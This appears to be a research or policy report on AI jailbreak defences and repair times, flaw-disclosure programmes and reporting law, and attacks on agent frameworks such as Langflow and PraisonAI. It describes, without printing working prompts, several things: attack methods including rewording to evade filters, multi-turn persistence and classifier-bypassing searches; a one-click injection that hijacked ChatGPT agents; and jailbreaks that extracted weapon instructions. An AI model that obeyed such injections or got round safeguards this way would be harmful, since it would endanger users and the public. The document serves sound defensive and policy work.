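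Persistence can help an attacker even without a sophisticated search. Cisco compared single-message attacks with longer conversations on 15 hosted models. Longer conversations raised the success rate from 2% to 11% against Claude Opus 4.5 and from 3% to 25% against GPT-5.4, but they were less successful than single messages against three of Amazon's models.

Expert attackers now need longer to find a universal jailbreak. The UK government said in December 2025 that its testers had gone from needing minutes to needing several hours between model generations, roughly a 40-fold increase. The testers had still got past the safeguards of every system they tested. In May 2026, The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* reported that the same team had obtained hacking tips from OpenAI's newest chatbot in about six hours.

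The order of the models in FAR.AI's test therefore seems more reliable than the zeros. F5 Labs (2026), the research arm of a security company, also ranked Claude Fable 5 first for security in August and Grok 4.5 last.

### Four ways to repair a hosted model

Suppose the library's assistant still gives away the endings of detective novels to anyone who asks for a quiz with an answer key. The company that runs the underlying model can respond by blocking the text of the request, retraining a classifier, retraining the model or watching for accounts that misuse it.

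The fastest repair is to add the jailbreak's known wording to a filter, so that anyone who pastes it in gets a refusal. Someone who changes the wording, for example by asking for a crossword instead, may still succeed. When Shen and colleagues reworded jailbreaks that OpenAI had apparently blocked this way, they recovered about half of the lost success rate.

One reported jailbreak can be enough to train a classifier that stops most similar attacks. In *Rapid Response* (2024), Peng, Michael and colleagues showed a language model a single jailbreak of each type, had it write many variations, and trained a classifier on the results. The success rate of attacks of the same types fell by a factor of more than 240. The classifier was less effective against attacks that differed more from the examples, whose success rate fell by a factor of more than 15.

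Developers can train Anthropic's constitutional classifiers before anyone reports a jailbreak. They write rules in ordinary language about which subjects are forbidden and which are allowed, and a model uses these rules (the "constitution") to generate training examples for the classifiers. If the rules change, the developers can generate new examples and train again. Sharma, Tong and colleagues tested the method in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) with 10,000 machine-written jailbreak attempts. The classifiers reduced the success rate from 86% to 4.4%, but the system refused an extra 0.38% of ordinary users' traffic and needed 23.7% more computing power. When Anthropic then invited the public to attack a demonstration version, four of the 339 participants got through all eight levels, one of them with a universal jailbreak.

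Such checks now require less computation. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) used probes, which are small classifiers that read a model's internal representations while it is answering. Because the model computes those representations anyway, a probe adds almost no computation. The researchers set both probes and full-sized classifiers to refuse 0.1% of a collection of ordinary chats, and the probes stopped about the same share of attacks as the full-sized classifiers. But the attacks were static, so the result gives little evidence of how the probes would perform against a dynamic search.

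Classifiers also go out of date. For *JAILBREAKSOVERTIME*, Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) assembled 3,900 jailbreak attempts and 19,650 harmless requests dated from February to December 2023. They trained a classifier on the first month's data and did not update it. The share of jailbreaks it missed grew from 0.2% to 5.5% over the next nine months.

They then tried retraining the classifier every week. Having people label every request would be far too expensive, so they trained it on the labels it had given the previous week's requests.

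| Classifier | Jailbreaks caught when 0.1% of harmless requests are blocked |
|---|---:|
| Trained once, on the first month | 95.8% |
| Retrained weekly on its own verdicts | 99.7% |
| Retrained weekly on human labels | 99.7% |

The method works because most jailbreaks change gradually, so last week's classifier can still recognise nearly all of this week's. But the method needs enough human labels to start with. When the self-taught classifier started with only one week of them, it fell behind the one that people kept correcting.

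The classifier did much worse on unfamiliar kinds of attack. Piet and colleagues tested it on two kinds of machine-generated jailbreak, including the type Zou and colleagues had introduced, and it caught only 9% of one kind and 12% of the other. A different monitor caught 40% and 59%. When a request produced a harmful answer, this monitor separated the suspected jailbreak from the question and tried it with ten other harmful questions. If the answers covered at least five kinds of harm, it flagged the text as a jailbreak. Because it tested an attack's effect, it could detect unfamiliar ones, but it blocked 1% of harmless requests.

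The 99.7% figure probably overstates how well the classifier works. About 3,000 of the 3,900 attempts used just 76 jailbreaks from one website. The researchers sampled these jailbreaks repeatedly according to users' votes and paired them with different harmful questions. They also assumed that attackers did not know about the classifier and did not try to evade it.

Even a very low rate of false alarms matters on a large service. If a million requests arrive in a day and 1,000 of them are jailbreaks, a classifier with these results blocks 997 jailbreaks and about 1,000 harmless requests, so about half of the requests it blocks are false alarms.

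Retraining the model itself is a more thorough repair, because the model may learn to refuse the forbidden request however someone disguises it, but retraining is slow and expensive. Piet and colleagues say that the safety training of deployed models often lags the newest jailbreaks by months or more, which is their main reason for putting the defence in a separate classifier.

Account monitoring looks for patterns across many requests, so it is well suited to catching dynamic attacks, in which a program learns by trial and error and makes many errors along the way. Davies and colleagues, who invented the method that got past Anthropic's classifier, report in *Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs* (2026) that the method sets off many alarms during its search, so they recommend monitoring requests in batches. However, the finished jailbreak may work on the first attempt from a new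 account, and attackers can buy stolen accounts cheaply.

### How long repairs take

Public evidence on repair times comes from scattered cases. The quickest well-documented repair was to ChatGPT Agent, a version of ChatGPT that could operate a computer. According to the law firm Burges Salmon, testers from a US government centre found two new vulnerabilities in it. They could control a user's session in about half of their attempts by combining ordinary software bugs with a takeover of the agent. OpenAI deployed fixes within one business day.

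Jailbreaks can take much longer to fix than the faulty code in that case, and some reports may lead to nothing. Barton-Cooper told xAI in October 2025 about a universal jailbreak that had produced instructions for a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply. Barton-Cooper and Gleave say that AI companies decide for themselves when to update their safeguards and don't guarantee that they will act on a report. They want an independent organisation to publish how long each company takes to fix a jailbreak.

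Some weaknesses stay open because the developer has decided to leave them or to fix them later. Google says that fixing jailbreaks takes "long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts", so it does not consider a disclosure programme the right way to handle them. Barton-Cooper and Gleave disagree, and point out that a few examples can be enough to block a whole class of jailbreaks. The evidence partly supports both positions. Experiments with classifiers show that a developer can quickly stop a reported jailbreak and its close variants, but results from dynamic attacks show that this does not remove the underlying weakness.

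A developer may also judge that a jailbreak does little harm. A draft industry scheme, described in Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks*, gives the lowest score to jailbreaks that offer an attacker nothing beyond what other tools already provide, and these go through routine processes. In other cases, the repair would hurt legitimate users, as with the weakness in Claude that LayerX reported.

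### A weakness that survived retraining

KataGo, a Go program that plays far better than any human, shows how hard it can be to remove a weakness by training, even a well-known one. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained another program solely to beat it. Their program won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at full strength, although it was otherwise a poor player.

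The attacking program led KataGo to build a large ring of stones and then surrounded the ring. KataGo did not detect the danger until it was too late to escape. The program also won some games, though far fewer, against two other leading Go programs that it had never trained against. One of the researchers, Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur who later worked on FAR.AI's leaderboard, learned the trick by studying the games and beat KataGo without a computer's help. People could therefore learn a weakness that a program had discovered and pass it on like any jailbreak.

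KataGo's developers added examples of the trick to its training. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested that repair and two of their own by training new attackers against each version. For their own repairs, they trained attacker and defender against each other over several rounds, and built a Go program on a different type of neural network.

| Defence | Games won by a newly trained attacker |
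|---|---:|
| Training on examples of the trick | 91% |
| Repeated rounds of attack and defence | 81% |
| A different type of network | 78% |

The retrained programs could stop attacks they had encountered before, but most of the new attacks that worked reliably were variations on the same idea of surrounding a ring. Retraining had protected the programs only against particular cases of the trick.

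Such a problem should have been easy to fix in Go, because the rules never change and the winner is always clear. A language model has to deal with almost any text, and people disagree about what it should refuse. But the researchers could play as many games as they liked against their own copies of the Go programs. The provider of a hosted model can limit attempts and close accounts, and similar limits would have made the new Go attackers much harder to train.

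### Copies that no repair reaches

The developer of an open-weight model cannot impose such limits or repair the copies that people have already downloaded. Whoever runs a copy decides whether to add a classifier. FAR.AI's *A Toolkit for Estimating the Safety-Gap* cites a growing body of research in which people easily removed or bypassed the safeguards of open-weight models.

FAR.AI relied on this when it built its leaderboard. The researchers needed hundreds of harmful requests to test hosted models, and they used a jailbroken copy of DeepSeek-V4-Pro, an open-weight model, to write most of them. They used three other open-weight models to rate the requests, because hosted models often refused.

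The calculation of the attacker's lowest price should also include open-weight models. Once a copy without safeguards is in circulation, C falls close to zero for any task the model can do. Better safeguards on hosted models then prevent misuse only of abilities that open-weight models lack. Attackers can also practise on old copies for as long as they need, without losing an account or setting off a classifier, and then try the successful attacks on a similar hosted model.

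## Who is told about an AI flaw: disclosure rules since 2023

People who find a jailbreak often have trouble reporting it to the developer. *Arbitrary Cipher Attacks Against Large Language Models Do Not Require Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes how researchers tried to report a new kind of jailbreak that they had tested on models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. They wrote to Anthropic's user-safety address in April 2026 and again on 20 May, and got no meaningful reply. They then emailed individual safety researchers at addresses they had found on Anthropic's papers, and one answered. They told OpenAI through a web form and Google through its in-product reporting function.

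Even when a report reaches the right team, the developer might not tell competitors whose models have the same weakness, and its terms may forbid the finder from telling those competitors or the public.

### Which reports companies accept

In July 2023, several AI companies made voluntary safety commitments at the White House. Google (2023) cited them that October when it extended its bug bounty to weaknesses specific to AI. Piao and colleagues counted seven companies that changed the AI clauses of their disclosure policies in 2023 and at least 20 in 2024.

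Most companies still had no such clauses. Piao and colleagues searched company websites and bug bounty platforms for the policies of 264 companies, taken from lists of AI products kept by the market research firm Gartner. For 96 companies (36%), they found no way to report a vulnerability, not even an email address. Another 21 offered only a contact address or something similar. About 16% of the 264 accepted reports under a published policy without paying for them, and 40% ran bounties. Only 48 companies (18%) mentioned AI weaknesses.

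These overall figures don't represent the best-known chatbots well. Only 8% of model suppliers had no channel, compared with 68% of companies selling data science and machine learning platforms. But many products run on another company's model. Someone who discovers the library assistant's quiz trick would probably write to the library or the firm that built the assistant, and neither can retrain the model. Piao and colleagues recommend that such firms either forward reports or say whose models they use.

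The policies that mentioned AI differed in which weaknesses they covered. The table shows how often they named some of the main types and how often they accepted reports of them.

| Type of weakness | Times named | Times accepted |
|---|---:|---:|
| Access to other people's data | 9 | 9 |
| Copying a model by questioning it | 10 | 9 |
| Prompt injection | 14 | 10 |
| Harmful or insecure output | 22 | 10 |
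| Jailbreaks | 11 | 3 |
| Hallucination (false statements by a model) | 7 | 1 |

The study's figure of 27% for jailbreaks means three of the 11 policies that named them, not 27% of AI companies. It also doesn't show how companies whose policies never mentioned jailbreaks would treat a report of one. Cursor, which makes a coding assistant, fixed a prompt injection weakness that let attackers run code, even though its policy did not mention AI.

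Companies gave different reasons for excluding jailbreaks and similar problems. Google wrote that a jailbreak affects only the user's own session and that a complete fix may not be feasible. OpenAI wrote that problems with a model's behaviour are not separate vulnerabilities that it can fix directly. Other companies objected that the results were hard to reproduce or had no measurable effect on security.

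Many bounties pay for an attack's effect on a victim. SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program* reports that the programme Google launched in October 2025 excludes jailbreaks and prompt injections as such. But its top reward is for attacks that change a victim's account or data in one of Google's main products, so an injection that deleted someone's email would presumably qualify. Longpre and colleagues found that three of Google's four categories of prompt attack were in scope. In March 2026 OpenAI opened a public bounty that covers injections that take over another person's agent at least half the time. OpenAI leaves jailbreaks to occasional private campaigns.

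This approach covers damage to accounts and data better than harmful text and images. Piao and colleagues calculate that discrimination, toxic content and misinformation made up 41% of the publicly reported AI incidents they examined, but only 5% of the companies accepted reports of such problems. The 41% figure may be too high, because the incident database relies heavily on news coverage and probably misses many data leaks that companies fixed quietly.

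### Confidential bounties for jailbreaks

Anthropic and OpenAI pay for some jailbreaks. Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (2026) offers up to $35,000 for a new universal jailbreak that gets past the company's classifiers and extracts detailed answers to a set of harmful biology questions. Accepted applicants receive the questions and free access to a copy of the newest model with its safeguards. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) opened in April, offering $25,000 for the first universal jailbreak to get answers to all five of its biology questions. In July OpenAI turned it into an ongoing private programme and raised the reward to $50,000.

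Anthropic and OpenAI both require participants in their programmes to sign a non-disclosure agreement. Anthropic's terms forbid participants to reveal any jailbreak without the company's consent, even one it has already fixed. OpenAI's terms cover all prompts, answers, findings and communications. When Anthropic finds vulnerabilities in other people's software, however, it aims to publish the details of serious ones after 30 days and of the rest after 45 days, or once a patch is out.

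There is a reasonable case for treating jailbreaks more cautiously. A useful report of a biology jailbreak contains a method and may include answers that would help someone make a weapon. Even after a fix, reworded versions may get through and the original may work on other models, so a jailbreak that Anthropic counts as resolved can still help an attacker.

But the non-disclosure agreements cover far more than prompts and answers. Participants who obey them cannot tell the public that a model had a universal jailbreak or how long its developer took to respond. Barton-Cooper and Gleave also think it is legally unclear whether participants may warn another developer whose model has the same weakness. For ordinary vulnerabilities, Anthropic encourages finders to warn other affected organisations and asks them to send each one a separate report. Its unpaid programme for cyber jailbreaks of Claude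 Fable 5 also requires no non-disclosure agreement.

The terms may also deter skilled people. Katie Moussouris, who built Microsoft's first bug bounty, asked why anyone would sign such an agreement "for the privilege of telling an organization what's wrong with them". Barton-Cooper and Gleave quote an online commenter who was interested in OpenAI's biology bounty but thought the agreement was "a lot to ask". Nobody has counted how many people the terms deter.

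Google regards jailbreaks as a long-term content problem and asks users to report them inside its products. Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried both reporting functions. One let them mark an answer as unsafe but gave them no way to describe the jailbreak behind it, and they received no acknowledgement. The other was a form for legal complaints, with no promise of action. They consider neither suitable for reporting a dangerous universal jailbreak in detail, and they dispute Google's view that fixes must take a long time.

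Google's position is stronger on the workload that reports create. Anyone can write a jailbreak, and an open bounty could attract thousands of trivial ones. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Supports Public Disclosure for AI Safeguard Bypass Threats* reports that two British agencies, the National Cyber Security Centre and the AI Security Institute, warned that sorting and managing such reports could take considerable work. A narrow scope can reduce this work. OpenAI's public bounty, for example, rejects jailbreaks that only make a model rude or reveal what a search engine would easily find. Under such a rule, Google could still accept reports of dangerous jailbreaks, the ones it has the most reason to want.

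### Publishing when nobody answers

Pliny the Liberator turned to publishing after companies ignored private warnings, and xAI sent only an automated reply to Barton-Cooper's report. Earlier, Boucher and colleagues, cited by Piao and colleagues, told several companies that invisible changes to a text could mislead their language models. They got little response, and most of the companies did not fix the problem at the time.

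Outsiders can't easily tell why a company does not answer a report. Its staff may have too many reports, or nobody may be responsible for this kind of report. Barton-Cooper and Gleave suggest that some companies may fear lawsuits, because a written record of a known danger could later help someone prove negligence, but they do not identify a developer that ignored a report for this reason.

Publishing a flaw can force an unresponsive company to act, as Bugtraq's members argued in the 1990s, but publishing a jailbreak is riskier. An administrator who read on Bugtraq about a vulnerable mail server could at least switch it off. People who read about a jailbreak that gets a model to help with chemical weapons cannot protect themselves, because only the developer can repair a hosted model. Barton-Cooper and Gleave criticize developers, but they also say that a powerful jailbreak is not safe to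 post on social media before the developer has fixed it.

Publishing a prompt injection flaw early lets users protect themselves before the developer fixes it. Someone who learns that an agent obeys hidden instructions can disconnect it from their email until a fix arrives.

Some researchers publish their findings without the working prompts. *ADVERSA* (2026) tested jailbreaks on models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. It describes the general techniques that succeeded but leaves out the exact wording, which its author offered to share with other researchers on request. The author did not notify the three companies before publication, reasoning that the techniques were already well known.

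Withholding the prompts was a sensible precaution, but the reason for not telling the companies is weaker. FAR.AI's tests showed that new prompts based on well-known techniques can still get past a developer's safeguards. Developers also need the exact wording that worked to train a classifier, and a confidential report would have given it to them without helping attackers.

### Telling the other developers

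When a jailbreak works on several companies' models, the finder usually has to notify each company separately. To study the problem, Longpre and colleagues compared 12 systems for reporting AI flaws, including those of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, government agencies, security organisations and public databases of AI incidents. Between June and August 2025 they also consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations, including people who report flaws and people who receive the reports.

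They found five problems:

- Many AI researchers did not know that the reporting channels existed.
- It was often unclear which flaws a channel accepted, and different channels classified them differently.
- The forms asked for different information. One of OpenAI's had seven fields, while a form from MITRE, a US non-profit research organisation, had 53. Most did not ask which version of a model was affected or how the reporter had reached it, although developers said they needed both.
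- Reports seldom travelled beyond the organisation that first received them.
- Few forms gave guidance on evidence that is illegal even to possess, such as sexual images of children.

Sharing reports between developers matters most for jailbreaks that work on several developers' models. Eight of the 12 systems had some arrangement for coordinating with other organisations, but Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that AI developers shared reports with competitors. Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre (2026), in *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One*, estimate that filling in the forms to notify a dozen organisations could take a day or more. A finder who notifies only one developer leaves the other developers' models vulnerable to the same jailbreak.

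Members of the Frontier Model Forum can tell one another about flaws privately. Barton-Cooper and Gleave report that the Forum brokered an information-sharing agreement among members, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, that can cover jailbreaks and defences against them. They want members to use the agreement heavily and publish how much they use it. Without those figures, outsiders cannot tell whether a report to one member has reached the rest, so a careful finder still has to write to every member. The agreement does not cover developers outside the Forum.

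Longpre and colleagues built a form, FLARE-AI, that can send one report to several recipients. The reporter first indicates whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone could use it maliciously, and whether it involves sexual images of children. If it involves such images, the form directs the reporter to the proper authorities and does not accept the material. Otherwise, the reporter fills in up to about 30 items, six of them required. The form then suggests recipients based on the affected model, and the reporter chooses among them. By default, the system keeps no copy of the report.

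The system opened as a demonstration on 1 July 2026. Zhu and colleagues said at the time that it could deliver reports only to "a few organizations" that had agreed to receive them. Longpre and colleagues worked with organisations including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, MITRE and CERT/CC, and say that several of them had committed to connect to the system. Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms* identifies CERT/CC as one destination. The launch announcement gave no usage figures, and Longpre and colleagues left to future research whether the form increases reporting or speeds up repairs.

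In April 2025 CERT/CC published a note about two jailbreaks that worked on chatbots from several companies, including ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Its staff now work with a specialist AI team at the same institute to review reports from FLARE-AI and, where warranted, arrange disclosure with the affected companies. Lauren McIlvenny, who leads the AI team, told Carnegie Mellon University that many AI flaws had probably gone unreported. She added that people who report a flaw often tell only one company and don't check whether other products share it.

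### The proposal for a clearing house

Barton-Cooper and Gleave want an independent organisation to do for jailbreaks what CERT/CC does for software. It would accept reports all year from people whose identity it had checked, rate each jailbreak's severity on a common scale, and notify all affected developers and relevant government bodies at the same time. Developers would then have an embargo period to fix the jailbreak. The two cite an older custom in software security, under which embargoes lasted a few months. After the embargo, the finder could publish and would receive a bounty from a fund that the developers paid for. The organisation would also publish how long each company took to fix its jailbreaks.

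The idea of a central channel predates Barton-Cooper and Gleave's plan. Stanford CRFM's *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (2025) proposed a Disclosure Coordination Center to pass reports to everyone affected. Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta's *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) described a version in which organisations subscribe to labels, so Meta, for instance, would automatically receive any report labelled with the name of one of its Llama models. Barton-Cooper and Gleave's plan adds an independent judgement of severity and a limit on secrecy.

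An embargo on a software vulnerability can end when a patch is out, but CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, found that patches for weaknesses in machine learning often fix only part of the problem and can make a system slower or more expensive. Many jailbreaks may therefore never become safe to publish. Barton-Cooper and Gleave offer a partial solution. Finders would still keep full prompts and harmful answers confidential, but could describe their work in general terms after a repair or a fixed period. A general description can still show a skilled attacker where to look, but it is much less useful to everyone else.

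A second difficulty is that telling several developers and governments about a jailbreak at once makes a leak during the embargo more likely. A store of unrepaired jailbreaks would also be an attractive target for attackers. Longpre and colleagues acknowledge this danger in any system that centralises reports. FLARE-AI reduces it by not keeping copies of reports, but a clearing house could hardly avoid keeping them if it had to test jailbreaks, compare them and track their repair.

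*Position: Mind the Gap* (2024) objects more broadly that attempts to adapt existing disclosure procedures to AI are "doomed to fail", partly because it is unclear who owns a vulnerability in an AI system. If one company trains a model, a second alters it and a third builds it into a product, each can say that the repair is another's job. The paper acknowledges that some shortcomings can be fixed now, so it is a better argument against copying software rules unchanged than against a clearing house. Notifying all three companies would at least prevent each from assuming that another had dealt with the report.

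In *From bugs to bypasses*, a September 2025 post, the UK AI Security Institute and the National Cyber Security Centre welcomed public programmes for reporting ways around AI safeguards. They suggested that developers first define the scope clearly, fix the weaknesses they already know about and make reports easy to reproduce. Professional Security says the advice drew on the institute's work evaluating safeguards and helping to judge a public contest in attacking AI agents. The agencies cautioned that a programme does not in itself make a model safer. They left open how public such programmes should be and how developers should cooperate on attacks that transfer between models.

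UK AISI also receives information that outside researchers do not. It says that Anthropic and OpenAI gave it access to non-public tools and details of their safeguards so that it and its US counterpart could find weaknesses and help fix them. This arrangement avoids many reporting problems because the testers already know whom to tell. But it depends on the developer's cooperation and isn't available to someone who finds a jailbreak on their own.

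The clearing house would also depend on companies' cooperation. Barton-Cooper and Gleave report that Google DeepMind, SpaceXAI and Meta exclude jailbreaks from any disclosure programmes they have. Any of the three could also decline to join a clearing house, and its published repair times would then omit the companies outsiders know least about.

### Legal protection for finders

Testing a model for dangerous answers usually breaks its terms of use, so reporting a jailbreak usually means admitting to a violation. Many disclosure policies include a safe harbour, a promise not to take legal action against people who follow the policy's rules. Piao and colleagues found a safe harbour in 67% of the policies that mentioned AI and 18% of those that did not. Barton-Cooper and Gleave point out that the promise may not cover jailbreaks if the policy excludes them. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*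 (Longpre et al., 2025) lists the lack of legal protection among the main obstacles to outside testing.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes a legal safe harbour for people who test in good faith under published rules, disclose responsibly and do not misuse sensitive information. In a dispute, they would have to show that they had met these conditions. Without waiting for legislation, developers could explicitly permit testing and promise not to retaliate against people who report problems.

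The US Justice Department has told federal prosecutors since 2022 not to charge people under the main computer crime law for good-faith security research. The policy does not stop companies from suing researchers or closing their accounts. It is also unclear how well the policy fits jailbreaking, in which a customer may only type questions into a service they pay for.

### CVE numbers for AI weaknesses

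*Arbitrary Cipher Attacks* says that jailbreaks do not receive CVE numbers, which identify known software vulnerabilities in a public catalogue. Prompt injections sometimes do. In 2025 Microsoft assigned CVE-2025-32711 to a weakness in its Copilot assistant that let attackers extract a company's data by hiding instructions in an email. CERT/CC can also issue CVE numbers for flaws reported through FLARE-AI. In practice, a flaw is more likely to receive a number when it is specific to one product and the supplier can release a definite fix.

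This division makes some sense. A number is most useful to operators who have to install a fix themselves, because they can use it to check whether their version is affected. Users of a hosted model have nothing to install, so for them a number would mainly be a public record that the weakness existed and that the developer knew of it. Confidential bounties prevent such a record.

### Reporting duties in European law

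Some companies must now by law tell the authorities about attacks or serious harm. The main European duties come from the Cyber Resilience Act, which covers products with digital components, and the AI Act.

| Law | Who must report | What they must report | Deadline | When the duty applies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber Resilience Act, Article 14 | Makers of software and connected devices sold in the EU | Vulnerabilities that attackers are using, and severe security incidents | First warning within 24 hours, fuller notice within 72 | Since 11 September 2026 |
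| AI Act, Article 55 | Developers of the most capable general-purpose models | Serious incidents | Without undue delay | Since 2 August 2025 |
| AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk AI systems | Serious incidents | 15 days at most, and less in the gravest cases | Depends on when the high-risk rules start |

The Cyber Resilience Act requires a manufacturer to notify a national cybersecurity response team and the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA. It must also tell affected users, and it must send a final report on the vulnerability within 14 days of a fix or workaround becoming available. The Act's main security requirements do not apply until December 2027, but the reporting duty already covers products that were on sale before then.

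The Act applies more clearly to the library's image plugin than to its chatbot. A company that sold the plugin would have 24 hours to send the first warning after learning that attackers were using it to read private files. A model that people reach only as an online service is mostly outside the Act. The duty also requires reliable evidence that a malicious actor has exploited a vulnerability in a system without the system owner's permission. A hidden instruction that makes an agent leak its user's email could meet that test, but a customer jailbreaking a chatbot through their own account meets it much less clearly.

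The AI Act's disclosure duties depend on the harm caused. The Act defines a serious incident as one that leads to death or serious damage to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of fundamental rights obligations, or serious damage to property or the environment. The European Commission gained the power to fine developers of general-purpose models in August 2026. The rules for high-risk systems, which include some AI used in hiring, education and policing, were due to start that month. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them to as late as December 2027 for those uses and August 2028 for AI built into products that other safety laws regulate.

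A researcher who privately shows a developer a universal jailbreak for chemical weapons would therefore not normally trigger any of these duties, as long as nobody had used it to attack a system or cause harm. FLARE-AI also does not produce reports for regulators such as the EU's AI Office, so a company that receives a report through it and has a legal duty to notify the authorities must do so separately.

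## Attacks on agent frameworks and plugins within hours of disclosure, 2025–2026

When the developers of self-hosted agent software publish a vulnerability, attackers and operators can read the notice at the same time. An attacker then needs only one working exploit, while each operator has to fix their own copy.

### Many copies and valuable keys

Suppose the library stops renting its assistant and builds one with Langflow, a free program for assembling AI agents on screen from ready-made blocks. Such programs are called agent frameworks. The library runs Langflow on its own server, as many other organisations do. A mistake in Langflow's code is present on all these servers, and an exploit written for one will usually work on the rest.

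An agent's server is also a more valuable target than most servers of its size because it typically stores API keys for the models the agent uses, along with passwords for databases and cloud accounts. One break-in can therefore give an attacker access to several other services. Operators add plugins written by strangers, and these often run with the same access as the agent.

Hosted agents can have equally serious vulnerabilities, but the company that runs them can fix them for everyone. Zenity Labs, a security company's research group, found one it called AgentForger in ChatGPT's Workspace Agents, which employees can connect to their email, chat and shared files. An attacker could put instructions in a link to the page for building agents, and the page carried them out as soon as a logged-in user opened the link. In the researchers' demonstration, one click created an agent that used the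 victim's existing connections without asking for approval. The agent checked the victim's inbox every five minutes for new instructions and emailed back the results.

The researchers reported AgentForger on 4 June 2026, and OpenAI fixed it on 8 June. TechRadar's *Experts warn ChatGPT's Workspace Agent Builder can be hijacked* says that OpenAI removed the part of the link that held the instructions, and that nobody had detected any abuse. Zenity's *One Click, One Attacker-Controlled Agentic Insider* (2026) made the problem public on 23 July, 45 days after the fix. No systems were still vulnerable by then, so attackers who learned of the flaw from the publication could not exploit it.

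### Langflow, March 2026

The Langflow vulnerability let strangers run their own code on other people's servers. Langflow lets operators share an agent with visitors who have no password, and the function that served those visitors also accepted code from them. Requiring a login would have broken the sharing feature, so the developers had to stop the function from accepting code.

The unauthenticated remote code execution flaw in Langflow was public weeks before the official notice. *depthfirst Finds Unauthenticated RCE in Langflow* (Levin, 2026) described it on 10 February, outlined an exploit and implied that Langflow had already been fixed. According to The Hacker News, another researcher, Aviral Srivastava, reported the flaw to the developers on 26 February. If Srivastava had not seen Levin's post, this was a rediscovery within about two weeks.

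Langflow's advisory about the vulnerability appeared on GitHub at 20:05 UTC on 17 March. Within hours, the security company Sysdig set up vulnerable copies of Langflow as decoys. Sysdig's *CVE-2026-33017* (2026) puts the first attempt to exploit it at 16:04 the next day, 20 hours after the advisory.

Over 35 minutes, four internet addresses sent the decoys the same test. It ran a harmless command and sent the result to an outside server, showing the sender that the machine was vulnerable. Sysdig thinks one operator probably controlled all four addresses. The requests came from a widely used scanning program, but the template they used for this vulnerability was not in the program's public collection, so someone had probably written it privately.

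Two other addresses then sent custom scripts that searched the decoys' files. Just under 25 hours after the advisory, one of these addresses began copying the settings, where a real installation would keep its passwords and API keys. Both addresses sent data to the same server, so the six addresses recorded in 48 hours may represent only two attackers.

The attackers were quick, but they did not have to work out the exploit themselves. The copy of the advisory in OSV's *GHSA-vwmf-pq79-vjvx* (2026), an entry in a public database of open-source vulnerabilities, includes a working exploit, and OSV last changed that entry 11 minutes after the advisory came out. Sysdig stresses that no public exploit existed when the attacks began and that attackers worked from the advisory's description, but this is true only in the narrow sense that Sysdig had found no separate exploit on GitHub.

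Operators who tried to move just as quickly had no safe official release to install. On 25 March CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, added the vulnerability to its catalogue of those known to have been exploited and gave federal agencies until 8 April to apply the fix. On 26 March Engelberg and Ouzan (2026), in *Langflow CVE-2026-33017*, reported that the exploit still worked on version 1.8.2, the newest official release, which Langflow's release notes, the US national vulnerability database and GitHub had all listed as patched. The fix was in version 1.9.0, then available only as a development build. For at least nine days after the advisory, operators could install the newest official release, record the problem as solved and still be open to attack.

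Software other than Langflow has also had wrong patch information. *X.js* (2026), a study of vulnerabilities in packages for the Node.js programming platform, found 94 advisories whose exploits still worked on the version listed as patched. Some of these advisories may simply have named the wrong version. But in two packages, with more than 980,000 and 500,000 downloads a week, the exploit also worked on the latest release, which every advisory listed as safe.

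Ordinary criminals exploited the Langflow vulnerability next. Trend Micro, a security company, found attackers using it to install software that mines cryptocurrency at the victim's expense. SC Media's *Critical Langflow vulnerability exploited to deploy Monero cryptocurrency miner* dates the campaign to between 27 March and 15 April. The malware could also spread to other machines through reused login keys, a far more limited method than the early internet worms used.

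### PraisonAI, May 2026

PraisonAI is a much less popular framework than Langflow, with about 7,100 GitHub stars compared with 145,000. One of its older servers had password checks turned off by default, so anyone who could reach it could list its agents and run them. Intruders could not give the agents new instructions, because the server ignored their messages and ran the job the operator had set up. But repeated requests could run up the operator's bill for AI models, and if the job sent messages or changed files, it would do so each time.

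According to Sysdig's timings in *CVE-2026-44338* (Clark, 2026), GitHub published the advisory at 13:56 UTC on 11 May, and the first request aimed at PraisonAI arrived 3 hours and 44 minutes later, at 17:40. It came from a scanner that sent two bursts of about 70 requests each. The first burst checked for mistakes common to all kinds of websites. The second tried addresses used by AI agent software and included a request, sent without a password, for PraisonAI's list of agents.

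The scanner only probed whether servers were vulnerable and never tried to start an agent. There is no evidence that anyone followed the probe with an attack. The Langflow decoys, by contrast, recorded intruders testing the servers and then taking data from them. Clark expects that a separate tool would normally carry out the attack, which is plausible, but a probe can also come from a researcher counting vulnerable servers or from someone compiling a list that nobody uses.

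The figure of 3 hours and 44 minutes also depends on which publication counts as disclosure. MITRE's *PraisonAI ships and generates a legacy API server with authentication disabled* (2026), the official CVE record, was public at 13:35 UTC on 8 May, three days before GitHub's notice. That same afternoon, CISA noted in the record that a demonstration exploit existed. OSV's *GHSA-6rmh-7xcm-cpxj* (2026) explains the gap by showing that GitHub reviewed the advisory and added it to its main database on 11 May. Langflow's CVE record, by contrast, did not appear until 20 March, after the attacks had begun, according to OSV's *CVE-2026-33017* (2026).

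| Event | Clock starts at | Time to the event |
|---|---|---:|
| First recorded attack on Langflow | Levin's post, 10 February | 36 days |
| First recorded attack on Langflow | GitHub advisory, 17 March | 20 hours |
| First recorded attack on Langflow | CVE record, 20 March | −37 hours |
| First recorded probe of PraisonAI | CVE record, 8 May | 76 hours |
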